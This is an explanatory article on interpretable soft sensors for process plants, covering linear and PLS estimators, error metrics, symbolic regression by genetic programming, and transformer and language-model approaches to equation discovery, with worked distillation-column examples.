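# Interpretable soft sensors for the process industries: symbolic regression, attention models and the checking of predictions

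## What is a soft sensor, and why are many of them hard to check?

A soft sensor is a mathematical model that estimates a quantity an industrial plant cannot measure quickly, such as the purity of a product or the viscosity of a polymer. It calculates the estimate from quantities the plant can measure quickly, such as temperatures, pressures and flows. "Soft" is short for software, and soft sensors are also called inferential or virtual sensors. Refineries, steelworks, cement works, polymer plants and drug manufacturers use them. Many of the more accurate ones are black boxes, meaning that a person cannot follow how they turn the readings into an estimate. Researchers have therefore looked for soft sensors that people can interpret. Some are short equations that a computer finds by search, a method called symbolic regression. Others are neural networks with attention, which output a weight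 for each input along with the estimate.

Plants need soft sensors because quality data arrive late. Thermometers and flow meters give a reading every few seconds or minutes, but product quality is usually measured in a laboratory. Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*, give the usual interval as one sample per eight-hour shift, or one every 24 hours. For melt flow index, a measure of how easily a molten plastic flows, Farsang, Balogh and colleagues report two to four hours. Online analysers such as gas chromatographs are faster, but they still have a delay and need staff. Mejdell and Skogestad (1991), in *Estimation of Distillation Compositions from Multiple Temperature Measurements Using Partial-Least-Squares Regression*, put the typical delay at 10 to 20 minutes and noted that one employee for every three analysers was common.

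Those figures are old, but analysers still cause trouble. *A Hybrid Data-Driven Approach for the Optimization of an Industrial Alkylation Unit* (Fáber, Ľubušký and Paulen, 2026) describes a unit at the Slovnaft refinery in Bratislava whose analyser gave unreliable readings. There were 13,000 online samples and 18 laboratory samples to correct them with. Operators who don't know the product quality between samples keep a wider safety margin, which usually costs the plant money.

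### From past data to a live estimate

A soft sensor can be written as y = f(X), where y is the target variable and X is the set of input variables. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Analysis on Machine Learning Approaches for Interpretable and Stable Soft Sensors*, write f(d, X), where d is unknown noise. The function f can come from physics and chemistry, from past data, or from a mixture. The term "black box" is more useful when it is kept for models whose workings people can't follow. Much of the literature applies it to every data-driven model, even a linear regression with three coefficients, which anyone can follow.

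Lawrence and colleagues describe how a plant develops a working sensor from an idea. A small team, including a process engineer and the operator who watches the control panel, first works out how much money the estimate would save. Engineers then choose inputs based on what they know of the process, and delete outliers and gaps from the historical data. Next they align the fast inputs with the slow laboratory results, often by discarding every input reading that has no matching laboratory value. With readings every five minutes and one laboratory sample per shift, this leaves one row in 96.

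They fit a model on part of the remaining data and test it on the rest, trying a linear model first and something more complicated only if the linear one fails. Brunner, Siegl and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in the Development of Soft Sensors for Bioprocesses*, write the linear case as y = bX. Historical inputs and laboratory results determine the coefficients b, which the plant then multiplies by live inputs. Brunner and colleagues warn that the correlations behind b need not be causal. The sensor then runs for a while under observation in the plant's control system. If it keeps giving reasonable results, it becomes the measuring device in a control loop, and the plant adjusts valves according to its output.

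When the estimates go wrong, engineers look first for failed instruments, transmission faults and plant upsets. For cases where the inputs are sound, Lawrence and colleagues list four remedies: retraining on recent data, changing the type of model, changing the training algorithm or its starting values, and reducing overfitting. These all replace or refit the model without identifying the part that was wrong, which would be difficult to do with a black box.

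### A column with two inputs

A distillation column is a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling point. Vapour rises through a stack of trays while liquid runs down, and the component with the lower boiling point collects at the top. A condenser there turns the vapour back into liquid. Part of that liquid leaves as product, and the plant returns the rest, called the reflux, to the top tray. As the reflux runs down, it removes the higher-boiling component from the rising vapour, so more reflux gives a purer top product but takes more energy to boil again.

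Let y be the percentage of the heavier component, the impurity, in the top product. Let T be the temperature of one tray in the upper part of the column, in degrees above its normal value, and R the reflux flow in tonnes per hour above normal. Take this as the soft sensor (the numbers are illustrative):

y = 2.0 + 0.3T − 0.1R

In normal operation the estimate is 2.0%. If the tray is 2 degrees hotter than normal and the reflux is 1 tonne per hour above normal, the estimate is 2.0 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 2.5%.

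An engineer can check each sign against physics. The heavier component boils at a higher temperature, so a hotter tray holds more of it and more of it reaches the top. The plus sign before 0.3T is therefore right. The coefficient in −0.1R describes the effect of extra reflux at an unchanged tray temperature. Extra reflux cools the tray, but it also sharpens the separation on the trays above the thermometer, so the minus sign is right too.

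An equation with the correct signs can still give wrong estimates. Mejdell and Skogestad list several reasons why a single tray temperature is misleading. It depends on the composition of the feed and of the product at the other end of the column, and it changes with pressure. If the pressure rises, everything boils at a higher temperature, so T and the estimated impurity rise whether or not the product has changed. But an engineer can see that the equation has a temperature term, 0.3T, and no pressure term, and so can check whether a pressure change caused the error.

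### From linear estimators to neural networks

The column equation resembles the first soft sensors. In *The use of secondary measurements to improve control*, Weber and Brosilow (1972) estimated product quality on a simulated column as a linear combination of temperature, reflux and steam flow. Control based on the estimate was about as good as control with instantaneous composition measurements, and far better than holding any one tray at a constant temperature. Their design method included choosing measurements to limit the effects of modelling errors and noise. Two decades later, however, Mejdell and Skogestad tested this kind of estimator on their own example column and found it very sensitive to model error. Cao and colleagues date the general use of the name "soft sensor" to the mid-1980s.

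Part of the difficulty is that plant measurements move together. Suppose the tray in the example carries two thermometers, T1 and T2, which have always agreed. Then the historical data cannot separate these three soft sensors:

- y = 2.0 + 0.3T1 − 0.1R
- y = 2.0 + 0.15T1 + 0.15T2 − 0.1R
- y = 2.0 + 1.3T1 − 1.0T2 − 0.1R

All three give the same number whenever T1 = T2. The third is physically absurd, because a hotter reading on T2 lowers the estimated impurity, yet it fits the past data exactly as well as the other two. Ordinary least squares, which picks the coefficients with the smallest squared error, therefore has no unique solution. If a little noise makes the thermometers differ, there is a unique solution, but the noise largely determines how the effect is split between them, and can easily produce a coefficient of −1.0.

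Partial least squares (PLS) is the standard remedy, and Kim (2014) describes the algorithm in *Statistical Modeling Method for Efficiency Improvement of Industrial Processes*. After centring every variable on its mean, PLS gives each of the inputs X a weight proportional to its covariance with the target y (w ∝ Xᵀy) and adds up the weighted inputs to form a latent variable, t = Xw. It regresses y on t, subtracts the parts of X and y that t accounts for, and repeats the procedure on the remainder. After a chosen number of rounds, it converts the result algebraically into one coefficient per original input. Two thermometers with identical histories have identical covariances with y, so they get equal weights in every round, and PLS arrives at 0.15T1 + 0.15T2.

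Mejdell and Skogestad had the same problem with 41 temperatures from a simulated column. Estimating two product compositions from them required 82 coefficients, but with a two-component feed at constant pressure only three things could vary independently: the feed composition and the two product compositions. PLS performed well despite the column's nonlinear behaviour. In a companion paper, *Composition estimator in a pilot-plant distillation column using multiple temperatures* (1991), they ran a PLS estimator online with 11 tray temperatures. Kamohara, Takinami and colleagues, in *Integration of Product Quality Estimation and Operating Condition Monitoring for Efficient Operation*, later built a PLS sensor for impurities in an industrial ethylene plant, together with a monitor to test whether the sensor was still valid. PLS models are linear, and reviewers usually class them as highly interpretable,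 which is fair when there are only a few inputs. With 41 neighbouring temperatures, the coefficient for any one tray means little by itself because the temperatures change together.

Research has since moved to neural networks. A neural network computes many weighted sums of its inputs, applies a nonlinear function to each, and feeds the results into further sums. T might appear in dozens or thousands of these sums, so no single number shows its effect as 0.3 did. Lawrence and colleagues found that neural networks made up 48% of publications on data-driven soft sensors between 2015 and 2023, and PLS 11%. Plants seem to have adopted neural networks more slowly. Of the 534 publications that Lawrence and colleagues sorted by type of evidence, 13 reported industrial use. Three of those 13 used PLS, and none were among the 87 publications on deep networks. They concede that publication counts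 are a poor guide to practice. Kim cites a survey in which 15 Japanese companies alone had over 400 soft sensors running in 2009, most commonly using ordinary linear regression. In 2026, Fáber and colleagues still described many industrial soft sensors as deliberately simple.

### Measuring the error

Comparisons of soft sensors often use three numbers. In their formulas, yᵢ is the laboratory value of sample i, ŷᵢ is the estimate, ȳ is the mean of the laboratory values and n is the number of samples.

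- Root mean squared error: RMSE = √[(1/n) Σ(ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²]
- Mean absolute error: MAE = (1/n) Σ|ŷᵢ − yᵢ|
- Coefficient of determination: R² = 1 − Σ(ŷᵢ − yᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

RMSE and MAE are in the same units as the target. If the column sensor's errors on four samples are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 percentage points, the MAE is 0.20 and the RMSE is 0.26, because squaring gives the largest error more weight. In *From Sensor Readings to Predictions*, Budka, Eastwood and colleagues (2014) think this weighting is often right for industry, though they find MAE easier to explain to operators.

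R² (unrelated to the reflux R) compares the model with always predicting the mean. A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the mean, and negative values are worse. R² also depends on how much the target varied, so values from different plants are hard to compare. The same four errors give an R² of 0.72 if the standard deviation of the laboratory values is 0.5 points, and 0.22 if it is 0.3.

All three describe only the data that went into them. Fáber and colleagues trained a linear model and a small neural network on output from a process simulator. On simulated test data, the network had an RMSE of 0.013 in standardised units, far better than the linear model's 0.188. On laboratory samples from the real unit, the RMSE was 1.33 for the network, 0.47 for the linear model and 0.56 for the unreliable analyser. The laboratory test set was a fraction of 18 samples, so the exact figures are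 not very trustworthy, but the gap between the two models is wide. Fáber and colleagues suspect the network fitted peculiarities of the simulator.

### What there is to check

Budka and colleagues, some of whom worked at the chemical company Evonik, wrote that pure black boxes may struggle to win acceptance because operators need to trace a wrong prediction back to its cause. In *Virtual Sensing Technology in Process Industries*, Kano and Fujiwara (2013) reported that reliability was one of the practical problems raised in an industry questionnaire.

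Cao and colleagues classify ways of making a model understandable as intrinsic or post-hoc, and as global or local. A model is intrinsically interpretable if a person can read its form, as with the column equation or a small decision tree. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training. The best-known example is Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole (each degree on the tray adds 0.3 points), and a local one covers a single prediction (the hot tray contributed 0.6 points of today's 2.5%). The column equation provides both. A post-hoc explanation must also be faithful, meaning that it describes what the model actually computes.

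The same review proposes a score:

Interpretability(f) = αT(f) + βU(f)

T here is the transparency of the model f, and U is its understandability. Both take values between 0 and 1, as do the weights α and β, which reflect what matters in a given application. Nobody can compute this score as it stands, because the definition gives no procedure for finding T(f) or U(f). One could measure T by counting the terms in an equation, and U by testing engineers with questions about the model. Other measures would be as defensible and might rank the same models differently. Cao and colleagues themselves call interpretability subjective and dependent on context.

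It is more practical to ask what an engineer would want to verify before trusting a particular model:

- Which inputs does it use? A model that fits well offline is useless if it needs a reading that is unreliable or unavailable in real time.
- Do the signs agree with physics, as they do for T and R in the column?
- Are the effects the right size? If a past change of one degree on the tray came with a full point of impurity at constant reflux, 0.3 is too small, even though its sign is correct.
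- What happens at the limits? With normal reflux and the tray 8 degrees cold, the column equation gives 2.0 − 2.4 = −0.4% impurity, which is impossible. Anyone can find that with pencil and paper. In a large network someone has to think of trying that input. Perera, Ratnaweera and colleagues (2023), in *The role of artificial intelligence-driven soft sensors in advanced sustainable process industries*, warn that the performance of data-driven models is hard to guarantee outside the conditions that supplied their training data.
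- What happens when an instrument fails? Suppose the column is running normally, but T2 has drifted and reads 2 degrees high. The equation that uses only T1 still gives 2.0%. The PLS version gives 2.3%. The third version, with its coefficient of −1.0 on T2, gives 0.0%, a perfectly pure product, although on the historical data all three had exactly the same RMSE.

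## How does symbolic regression find an equation?

In ordinary regression, a person chooses the form of the equation. For the column equation, someone decided that the impurity was a constant plus a multiple of T plus a multiple of R, then fitted the three numbers by least squares. Symbolic regression searches for the form as well. Given the same data, it might return the same straight-line equation, put R in a denominator, or leave R out. The usual method is genetic programming, which the computer scientist John Koza popularised around 1990. Over hundreds of rounds, a program keeps a population of formulas, makes altered copies of the better ones and discards most of the rest.

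### Formulas as trees

Cutting a formula at an arbitrary place leaves nonsense such as "x/y + α exp(". Programs therefore usually store formulas as trees, which come apart cleanly. Dow Global Technologies' *Inferential sensors developed using three-dimensional pareto-front genetic programming*, a patent granted in 2012 for work by Guido Smits and Arthur Kordon, has this example, with inputs x, y and z and constants α and β:

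V = [x/y + α exp(−z)]^β

The top node of the tree is the last operation in the calculation, raising to a power. It has two branches. One is the single node β, and the other starts with a plus sign, which has two branches of its own. The left branch is a division sign with x and y below it. The right branch is a multiplication sign with α on one side and exp on the other. Exp has a minus sign below it, and the minus sign has z below it.

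That makes six operations (power, plus, divide, multiply, exp, minus) and five endpoints (x, y, z, α, β), for a total of 11 nodes. The column equation, 2.0 + 0.3T − 0.1R, has nine nodes.

### From random formulas to useful ones

The search starts with formulas built at random. The program picks a function for the top node, then a function, an input or a constant for each branch, and continues until every branch has ended. Engineers can add formulas that earlier studies suggested. Dow Global Technologies gives 100 to 1,000 formulas as the typical population size. Nearly all of these first formulas are useless, but some fit the data better than others.

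The program scores each formula's fitness by comparing its estimates for the historical data with the laboratory values. It then holds a tournament to choose which formulas reproduce. In the Dow method, the program draws three to five formulas at random, and the two most accurate become parents. Because the draw is random, a mediocre formula is sometimes drawn with weaker ones and becomes a parent, which keeps some variety in the population. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes PySR, a popular open-source tool that draws 12 formulas by default. It picks the fittest with probability 0.9, the second fittest with 0.09, and so on.

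Crossover swaps a branch of one parent for a branch of the other. Suppose the second parent is 2 log(x + yz), which has eight nodes. The program cuts exp(−z) out of the Dow formula and log(x + yz) out of the second parent, and exchanges them:

- V = [x/y + α log(x + yz)]^β, with 14 nodes
- V = 2 exp(−z), with five nodes

Both children are well-formed, because every branch of a tree is itself a complete formula. They may still be bad formulas. For example, the longer child is undefined when x + yz is negative.

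Mutation alters one formula at a time. It may turn a plus into a minus, replace x with z, rescale a constant, insert or delete a node, or grow a new branch. Dow's method produces children by crossover and then mutates some of them. By default, PySR uses crossover in 1% of its steps and mutation in the rest.

Neither operation is good at finding constants. Suppose the search finds y = a + bT − cR, the right form for the column, but with b = −3 instead of 0.3. The estimates are far off, the formula loses its tournaments, and the right form disappears along with the wrong number. As Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Call for Action*, early genetic programming drew its constants at random and had this weakness. Newer tools fit the constants inside the search. PySR periodically runs a few steps of BFGS, a standard optimisation method that adjusts all the constants together to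 lower the error. In Aldeia and colleagues' comparison of 25 methods, most of the top performers fitted constants in some such way.

The program also simplifies expressions. *SymTorch* (2026) gives the example of x + x + x, which becomes 3x, cutting five nodes to three. PySR does this only occasionally, because simplifying can remove expressions that are one mutation away from a useful one. Cranmer's example is x·x − x·x, which a strict simplifier would reduce to zero. A single mutation turns it into x·x − x·y, which may fit the data.

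After each round, the program discards some formulas. Dow's program might pool 100 existing formulas with 100 children and keep the best 100. PySR replaces the oldest formulas instead of the worst, so that an early success can't take over the population. The search stops after a fixed number of generations, typically a few hundred to a thousand in Dow's case, or when it runs out of time. There may still be a better formula that the search hasn't found.

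### Accuracy, complexity and smoothness

Selecting formulas on accuracy alone usually favors the longest ones. Smits and Kordon therefore score each candidate on three criteria, and Dow Global Technologies lists several ways to measure each criterion.

The options for measuring accuracy include R² and the correlation coefficient, which are not interchangeable. If every estimate is exactly double the laboratory value, the correlation is perfect but R² is very poor.

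Complexity can be the number of nodes or levels in the tree. The Dow formula has 11 nodes on six levels. Another option is to count the nodes below each node and add up the counts, so that nesting raises the total. Both xy + z and sin(exp(√(log x))) have five nodes, but this total is 6 for xy + z and 10 for the nested formula, which better matches how hard they are to read.

By default, PySR measures an equation's complexity by counting its nodes, but users can change this rule. Cranmer argues that the simplest formula is the one its user finds easiest to interpret, so a function familiar to particle physicists might be penalized in fluid dynamics. By the same argument, someone modeling a chemical plant could assign a low complexity to exp(−a/T), because chemical engineers know it as the way reaction rates depend on absolute temperature.

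These choices make published formula lengths hard to compare. *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (2025) points out that each tool in a standard benchmark could report its own measure of length, and counts the nodes of the simplified formula instead. Aldeia and colleagues count nodes before simplifying, because automatic simplification is unreliable and sometimes makes a formula longer.

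Scoring formulas for smoothness is meant to favour those that behave sensibly outside the training data. One of Dow's measures samples the formula over the training range and records how much its output varies. This seems a poor choice, since the output of a steep straight line varies a lot even though the line is perfectly smooth. Recording how much the slope varies avoids the problem, because a straight line has a constant slope. Dow's remaining measure finds the degree of polynomial needed to approximate each function node within a set tolerance, then adds up the degrees. With a tolerance of 0.01, a straight line is enough for exp(−z) if z ranges only from 0 to 0.1 in the training data, but a range of 0 to 5 requires a fourth-degree polynomial. The same node can therefore count as more strongly curved in one plant than in another.

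### Choosing from the Pareto front

Take five candidates for the column, with illustrative errors:

| Nodes | RMSE | Formula for y |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.40 | 2.0 + T |
| 5 | 0.25 | 2.0 + 0.3T |
| 7 | 0.26 | 2.0 + T/(R + 4) |
| 9 | 0.18 | 2.0 + 0.3T − 0.1R |
| 21 | 0.17 | 2.0 + 0.3T − 0.1R + 0.1R sin(3T)/exp(T) |

The seven-node formula is longer and less accurate than the five-node one, so the five-node formula dominates it. No formula dominates any of the other four, because among them each longer formula is more accurate than the shorter ones. Those four make up the Pareto front.

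Going from three nodes to five lowers the error by 0.075 percentage points per added node. From five to nine the gain is about 0.018 per node, and from nine to 21 it is less than 0.001. An engineer might well stop at nine, because the remaining gain of 0.01 percentage points is probably smaller than the error of the laboratory measurement, and the 12 extra nodes make the predicted impurity oscillate with tray temperature, which does not happen in a real distillation column. The extra nodes are also dangerous. If the tray is 8 degrees below normal and the reflux 1 tonne per hour above, the nine-node formula gives an impurity of −0.5%, which is wrong but easy to recognise as a small overshoot, while the 21-node formula gives about 270%.

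The older alternative to a Pareto front is to combine error and length into one score, such as the error plus a fixed penalty for each node. With these five candidates, any penalty between 0.0008 and 0.0175 per node selects the nine-node formula. A higher penalty selects a shorter formula, and a lower one selects the 21-node formula. Users can't know the right penalty before seeing the candidates, and a Pareto front doesn't require them to set one. PySR keeps the most accurate formula it has found at each length and shows the user the whole list. It can also select a formula automatically, using one of three rules named accuracy, score and best, which balance error and length differently. *Precision phenomenology of the PDF-BSM interplay* (2025), a work on particle collisions, uses all three to see how well each works with noise.

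A third criterion, smoothness, can bring a dominated formula back onto the front if it is smoother than its rivals. It would not do so here, because 2.0 + 0.3T is a straight line, while the seven-node formula contains the nonlinear term T/(R + 4), which divides by zero when the reflux falls 4 tonnes per hour below normal.

Dow Global Technologies reports one full run of the three-criterion method, on emissions of volatile organic compounds (VOC) from a chemical plant. There were eight candidate inputs and 251 training points. Very few of the final 100 formulas lay on the front, and the developers chose this one:

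VOC = 8.0746 + 6.0157 × 10⁻¹⁴ · Rate^1.953 · Hopper Weight · (Vacuum + Pellet Water Temperature)

The formula has 13 nodes, uses four of the eight inputs and has a correlation of 0.93 with the training data. The developers tested it on 108 points that lay 20% outside the training range and found that it extrapolated better than a neural network trained on the same data. But it adds a vacuum reading to a water temperature. These have different units, so the sum has no physical meaning, and its value would change if someone switched from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Anyone who reads the formula can see this. Process knowledge can also rule out such sums during the search.

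### Where the search breaks down

There are too many possible formulas to try them all. With four arithmetic operators and three possible endpoints (T, R or a constant), there are 36 formulas with three nodes, 870,912 with nine and about 3 quadrillion with 21. Many are duplicates, such as T + R and R + T, but removing them still leaves too many to try. With ten inputs instead of two, the number of nine-node formulas rises to 577 million. *How AI Agents Discover Scientific Equations* (2026) allowed Operon, a fast genetic programming tool, at most two million evaluations per search. The general problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly.

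A search therefore tests only a tiny sample of the possible formulas, and two runs with different random numbers may return different ones. This is more likely with plant data. With the two thermometers that always agree, for example, one run may end with 0.3T1 and the next with 0.3T2. Aldeia and colleagues ran every method 30 times on each dataset and plotted the best result, which they describe as an optimistic view. An engineer who runs the search once gets a typical result rather than the best of 30. Repeating the search at least shows which parts of the formula recur.

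Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Score to Diagnosis*, test stability in another way. Their add-on, PostDiag, fits a formula's constants to part of the data and checks its level, slope and roughness in small regions of the rest. It then refits the constants many times on random resamples and measures how much the formula's behaviour changes:

- If the formula fits and stays stable, PostDiag keeps it.
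- If it is stable but wrong in some region, it needs a repair there.
- If it fits but changes with every resample, it probably has redundant parts and should be simplified.
- If it neither fits nor stays stable, it needs rewriting.

A language model edits the formula and returns it to the search. Li, Hu and colleagues added PostDiag to seven search tools and reported better accuracy and faster convergence. The soft sensor with 1.3T1 − 1.0T2 would be a natural candidate for simplification, since noise can make its coefficients vary widely between resamples.

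Formulas in the population also accumulate useless terms, called bloat. A term like 0.0001 sin(R) barely changes the estimates, so a search that rewards only accuracy does little to remove it. PySR counters this by lowering the fitness of formulas whose length has recently become common. Short formulas then keep evolving alongside long ones.

Random changes also waste effort, because most of them make the formula worse. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two neural networks to make better changes. One picks the replacement symbol in a mutation, and was trained on pairs of formulas in which one fits the data better than the other. The second network picks the branches to swap in a crossover. *GESR* reports a 33% gain in search efficiency.

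Noise is harder to deal with, because laboratory values contain random errors and a long enough formula can fit both the errors and the process. As the formula grows, its training RMSE keeps falling while its estimates for new samples get worse. The usual protection is to hold back some data for testing, but plants with one laboratory sample per shift have little to spare.

Some equations found by symbolic regression are too complicated to interpret easily. In the comparison by Aldeia and colleagues, the equation that most closely matched the accepted model for one set of supernova data had 29 nodes and an R² of 1.00. It multiplies and divides expressions containing three sines, one of which has an exponential inside it. Each step can be followed on paper, but it would be hard to tell how a small increase in x would change the prediction, so for an engineer the equation is not much better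 than a black box.

### Recovering a law and fitting data

Researchers test symbolic regression tools in two ways. In a recovery test, the data come from a known formula, and the tool has to return that formula or an algebraic equivalent. In a fitting test, the formula is unknown, and the tool only has to predict well. SRBench, the most common benchmark, originally had 130 recovery problems and 122 fitting problems, according to *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression*.

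Symbolic regression can find an accurate equation far more often than it recovers the right formula. *MOSAIC-SR* (2026) reports that one genetic programming method, SBP-GP, was accurate on 87.3% of a set of easy problems but recovered the right formula for only 8.0%.

Kepler's third law shows how this happens. The square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of its distance from the sun. Aldeia and colleagues gave 25 methods the six data points that Kepler had, in standardised units. The result closest to the law, with an R² of 1.00, was this:

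period = 1.98 tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78

Because tanh levels off, the period in this formula hardly increases beyond a certain distance a. The formula fits the six planets almost perfectly but would be badly wrong for Neptune. On the 12 small datasets of this kind, most of them from physics and astronomy, the methods recovered only one known law, Leavitt's relation between the brightness of certain stars and the logarithm of their period. This was partly because of noise. With Hubble's data on galaxies, even the accepted law doesn't reach an R² of 1, and a longer formula that scores higher is probably fitting measurement errors.

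In a plant, symbolic regression is nearly always used to fit data. No textbook law gives the melt flow index of a polymer from 30 instrument readings, so a recovery rate of 5% or 50% is little direct evidence of how good a soft sensor would be. It is, however, a reason for caution about reading physics into the result. A formula can be short and accurate and still have the wrong form, as in Kepler's case, and this becomes apparent when conditions move outside the range of the data.

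### PySR, Operon and the benchmarks

PySR and Operon, two of the best-known general tools, both use genetic programming, fit constants during the search and return a Pareto front. By default, PySR evolves 40 separate populations of 1,000 formulas each and lets good formulas migrate between them. Operon is built for speed and fits its constants by nonlinear least squares.

PySR clearly recovers more formulas than Operon, but Operon is faster. *ERBench* (2026) compared six methods and found that only PySR recovered more than a trivial share of the formulas, while Operon recovered almost none. PySR was almost perfect on formulas with one to three operators and did worse on longer ones. *MOSAIC-SR* tested both methods on six sets of formulas and found that Operon ran 11 to 30 times faster than PySR, but recovered fewer formulas and fitted fewer accurately in every set.

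The same work added irrelevant inputs to the data, making it more like data from a plant with dozens of instruments. With these inputs, PySR's recovery rate on the easy problems fell from 60% to 20%, which is a strong reason to choose inputs carefully before the search starts.

For fitting, the ranking is much less clear. Aldeia and colleagues tested their 25 methods on 12 datasets with no known formula, after up to six hours of tuning and an hour of training per run. Brush, GP-GOMEA and GPZGD, which are also genetic programming tools but have had less attention, were among the highest scorers overall. No method was best on every dataset, and some that did badly overall were the best on a particular one, so an engineer with a new dataset would do well to try several.

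*Research*, PySR's list of published uses, includes a few close to process work. Researchers at Imperial College London and the University of Manchester used genetic programming to recover the rate laws of catalytic reactions from limited, noisy data. A team at Samsung found formulas for the internal state of lithium-ion batteries. These formulas matched a detailed physical model and ran orders of magnitude faster, although all the team's data came from simulations.

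### Pretrained transformers

Genetic programming starts a new search for every dataset, whereas a pretrained transformer does most of the computation in advance, during training. The transformer is a neural network of the kind used in language models, trained on millions of artificial examples to turn a table of numbers into a formula. *Symbolic Regression via Latent Iterative Refinement* (2026) used about 13.4 million random formulas with up to ten variables, each with 200 data points whose inputs lay between −10 and 10. Once trained, such a network can suggest a formula for new data very quickly.

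Voigt, Kahlmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Generalization in Pre-Trained Symbolic Regression*, tested how well this works on unfamiliar data. They used 144 known formulas and gave each method 255 points per formula. The methods included four pretrained transformers and a fifth method that adds a search to one of them. When the inputs covered the same range as in pretraining, the best transformer, NeSymReS, recovered 31% of the formulas, SymFormer recovered 12%, and two others recovered almost none. PySR recovered just over 45%. NeSymReS and SymFormer recovered fewer formulas when the inputs came from a narrower range, and fewer still when the inputs came from outside the pretraining range, while PySR's rate stayed about the same.

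The force on an electric charge, F = qE, illustrates the problem. A transformer called E2E returned 0.998qE inside its pretraining range but 1.02qE + 0.014q − 0.039E outside it. The extra terms have no basis in physics, but they are small near the training data, so the fit looks fine. In another test, a little noise in y made nearly all the transformers fail, even on an equation as simple as y = x².

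Plant data are noisy and can have large values, such as a flow of 5,000 kilograms per hour. Rescaling the inputs to a standard range does not seem to be enough, because E2E already does that and still recovers almost no formulas. Voigt and colleagues think these networks recognise patterns from pretraining instead of working out how a formula is put together, and their experiments suggest that more pretraining data would not solve the problem. They still consider the networks useful for quick first guesses when the data resemble the pretraining examples. A soft sensor project can usually wait a few hours for a search, so speed matters less.

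### Language models that write formulas or steer the search

General language models contain knowledge that a genetic search lacks, such as that reaction rates often depend exponentially on temperature, but they are less good at interpreting columns of numbers. *SymbolicLM* (Yao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) gave several of them data and asked for the formula. GPT-5.5 produced one within the error tolerance for 34% of problems and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for 1%, compared with 51% for PySR.

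The small model was then trained on 160,000 equations, with rewards for correct structure and consistent units. This training raised its score from 1% to 46%, and several rounds of revision against the data raised it to 55%. On a separate set of 119 physics equations, it scored 64.7% and PySR 63.9%, a difference of one equation. On a set of familiar equations rewritten in unfamiliar forms, it scored 41% and PySR 34%.

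Another approach is to let the language model steer while a conventional search does the arithmetic. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search*, compared several ways of dividing the work:

- The model writes the form of the equation, and a solver fits the constants.
- PySR produces the candidates, and the model decides which to keep.
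- The model chooses the variables, operators and maximum length, PySR searches within those limits, and fixed numerical rules decide what to keep.

The comparison also included PySR alone and two existing systems in which a language model runs most of the process. On 74 physics equations, the version in which the model only set the limits was the most accurate, slightly ahead of the one in which it picked the winners. It used about 4% as many tokens (units of text) as the first existing system and 3% as many as the second. On seven harder problems, models that wrote equations did very well when the answer had a standard scientific form but failed badly when it was unusual. Models that judged candidates were erratic because they could not reliably distinguish formulas with slightly different errors.

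*InsightSR* (2026) also uses a language model to narrow PySR's search, and recovered 95% of a set of physics equations exactly. Those equations come from Richard Feynman's lectures, which any language model's training data probably covered, so part of that success may come from memorization. On the rewritten equations, where memorization helps less, it recovered 80%, compared with 50% for the previous best method. With a little noise in the physics data, it scored 79% on a measure that allows a 10% error.

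Other evidence favours letting the language model write the equations. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, Song, Lu and colleagues (2025) had models propose equations for nonlinear dynamical systems and revise them over hundreds of rounds, using the errors as feedback. The models did much better than PySR, especially on data outside the training range. Xie and colleagues may have reached a different conclusion because their problems and the amount of revision differed. Both studies tested the formulas numerically rather than relying on the models to pick the best one.

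Only a few of these experiments used real data with no known law. Xie and colleagues tried one, predicting how many charging cycles a lithium-ion battery will last. Their system picked out a single input, d, the largest drop in the battery's discharge curve between cycles 10 and 100, and returned this formula for the lifetime N:

log₁₀ N = 3.208 − 9.535d + 4.475|0.0411 − d|

On 40 batteries kept for testing, R² was 0.83 and the typical error was about 19% of the lifetime. The formula predicts about 1,290 cycles for a battery with d = 0.02 ampere-hours and about 330 for one with d = 0.10. It consists of two straight lines that meet at d = 0.0411, which Xie and colleagues interpret as the border between mild and severe early degradation. Each additional 0.01 ampere-hours shortens the predicted life by 28% below the border and by 11% above it. The predicted life is therefore more sensitive to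 d in the range they call mild, and a battery engineer would probably want that explained before accepting their interpretation.

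## How is equation search adapted to plant data and process knowledge?

Symbolic regression works best with a few informative inputs and many reliable rows of data, but plants tend to have many overlapping inputs and few laboratory values. *Integrating Autoencoder and Heteroscedastic Noise Neural Networks* (Kay, Kay and colleagues, 2022, with co-authors from Unilever) studied a batch mixing process for a consumer product. In each batch, 28 instruments took about 7,000 readings each, and the laboratory measured viscosity once. Each batch therefore supplied about 196,000 possible inputs for one viscosity value, and the training set had only 30 batches.

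Chance alone produces convincing formulas from data like these. With 30 batches, an input unrelated to viscosity has a 5% chance of showing a correlation stronger than 0.36, positive or negative. Out of 196,000 unrelated inputs, about 9,800 would do so. A search that could combine them freely would easily fit all 30 batches.

Continuous plants usually have more rows, but their records have other defects. *Industrial Evolutionary Computing* (Kordon, Smits and Kotanchek, 2005), a tutorial based on work at Dow Chemical, points out that most process variables are in closed loops, where a controller keeps adjusting them. If a controller adds reflux whenever the product becomes impure, high reflux and high impurity appear together in the data. A search may then return a formula in which extra reflux makes the product less pure.

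### Choosing the inputs

Lawrence and colleagues recommend first using process knowledge to choose inputs, to keep redundant variables out of the model. Dow added a statistical step, and its teaching example cuts a spreadsheet of 50 variables and 1,000 data points to 5 variables and then to 120 points before the equation search begins. With four arithmetic operators, going from 50 inputs to 5 reduces the number of possible nine-node formulas from about 1.2 trillion to 28 million.

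Dow ranked the inputs with neural networks that are very quick to fit. The weights between the inputs and the hidden layer are random and fixed, so ordinary least squares can find the remaining weights in one step. The developers removed the least influential inputs one at a time and checked how accuracy changed on test data. A black-box model therefore helps decide which inputs the readable equation may contain. The final formula doesn't show which inputs the developers removed, so they need to keep a record.

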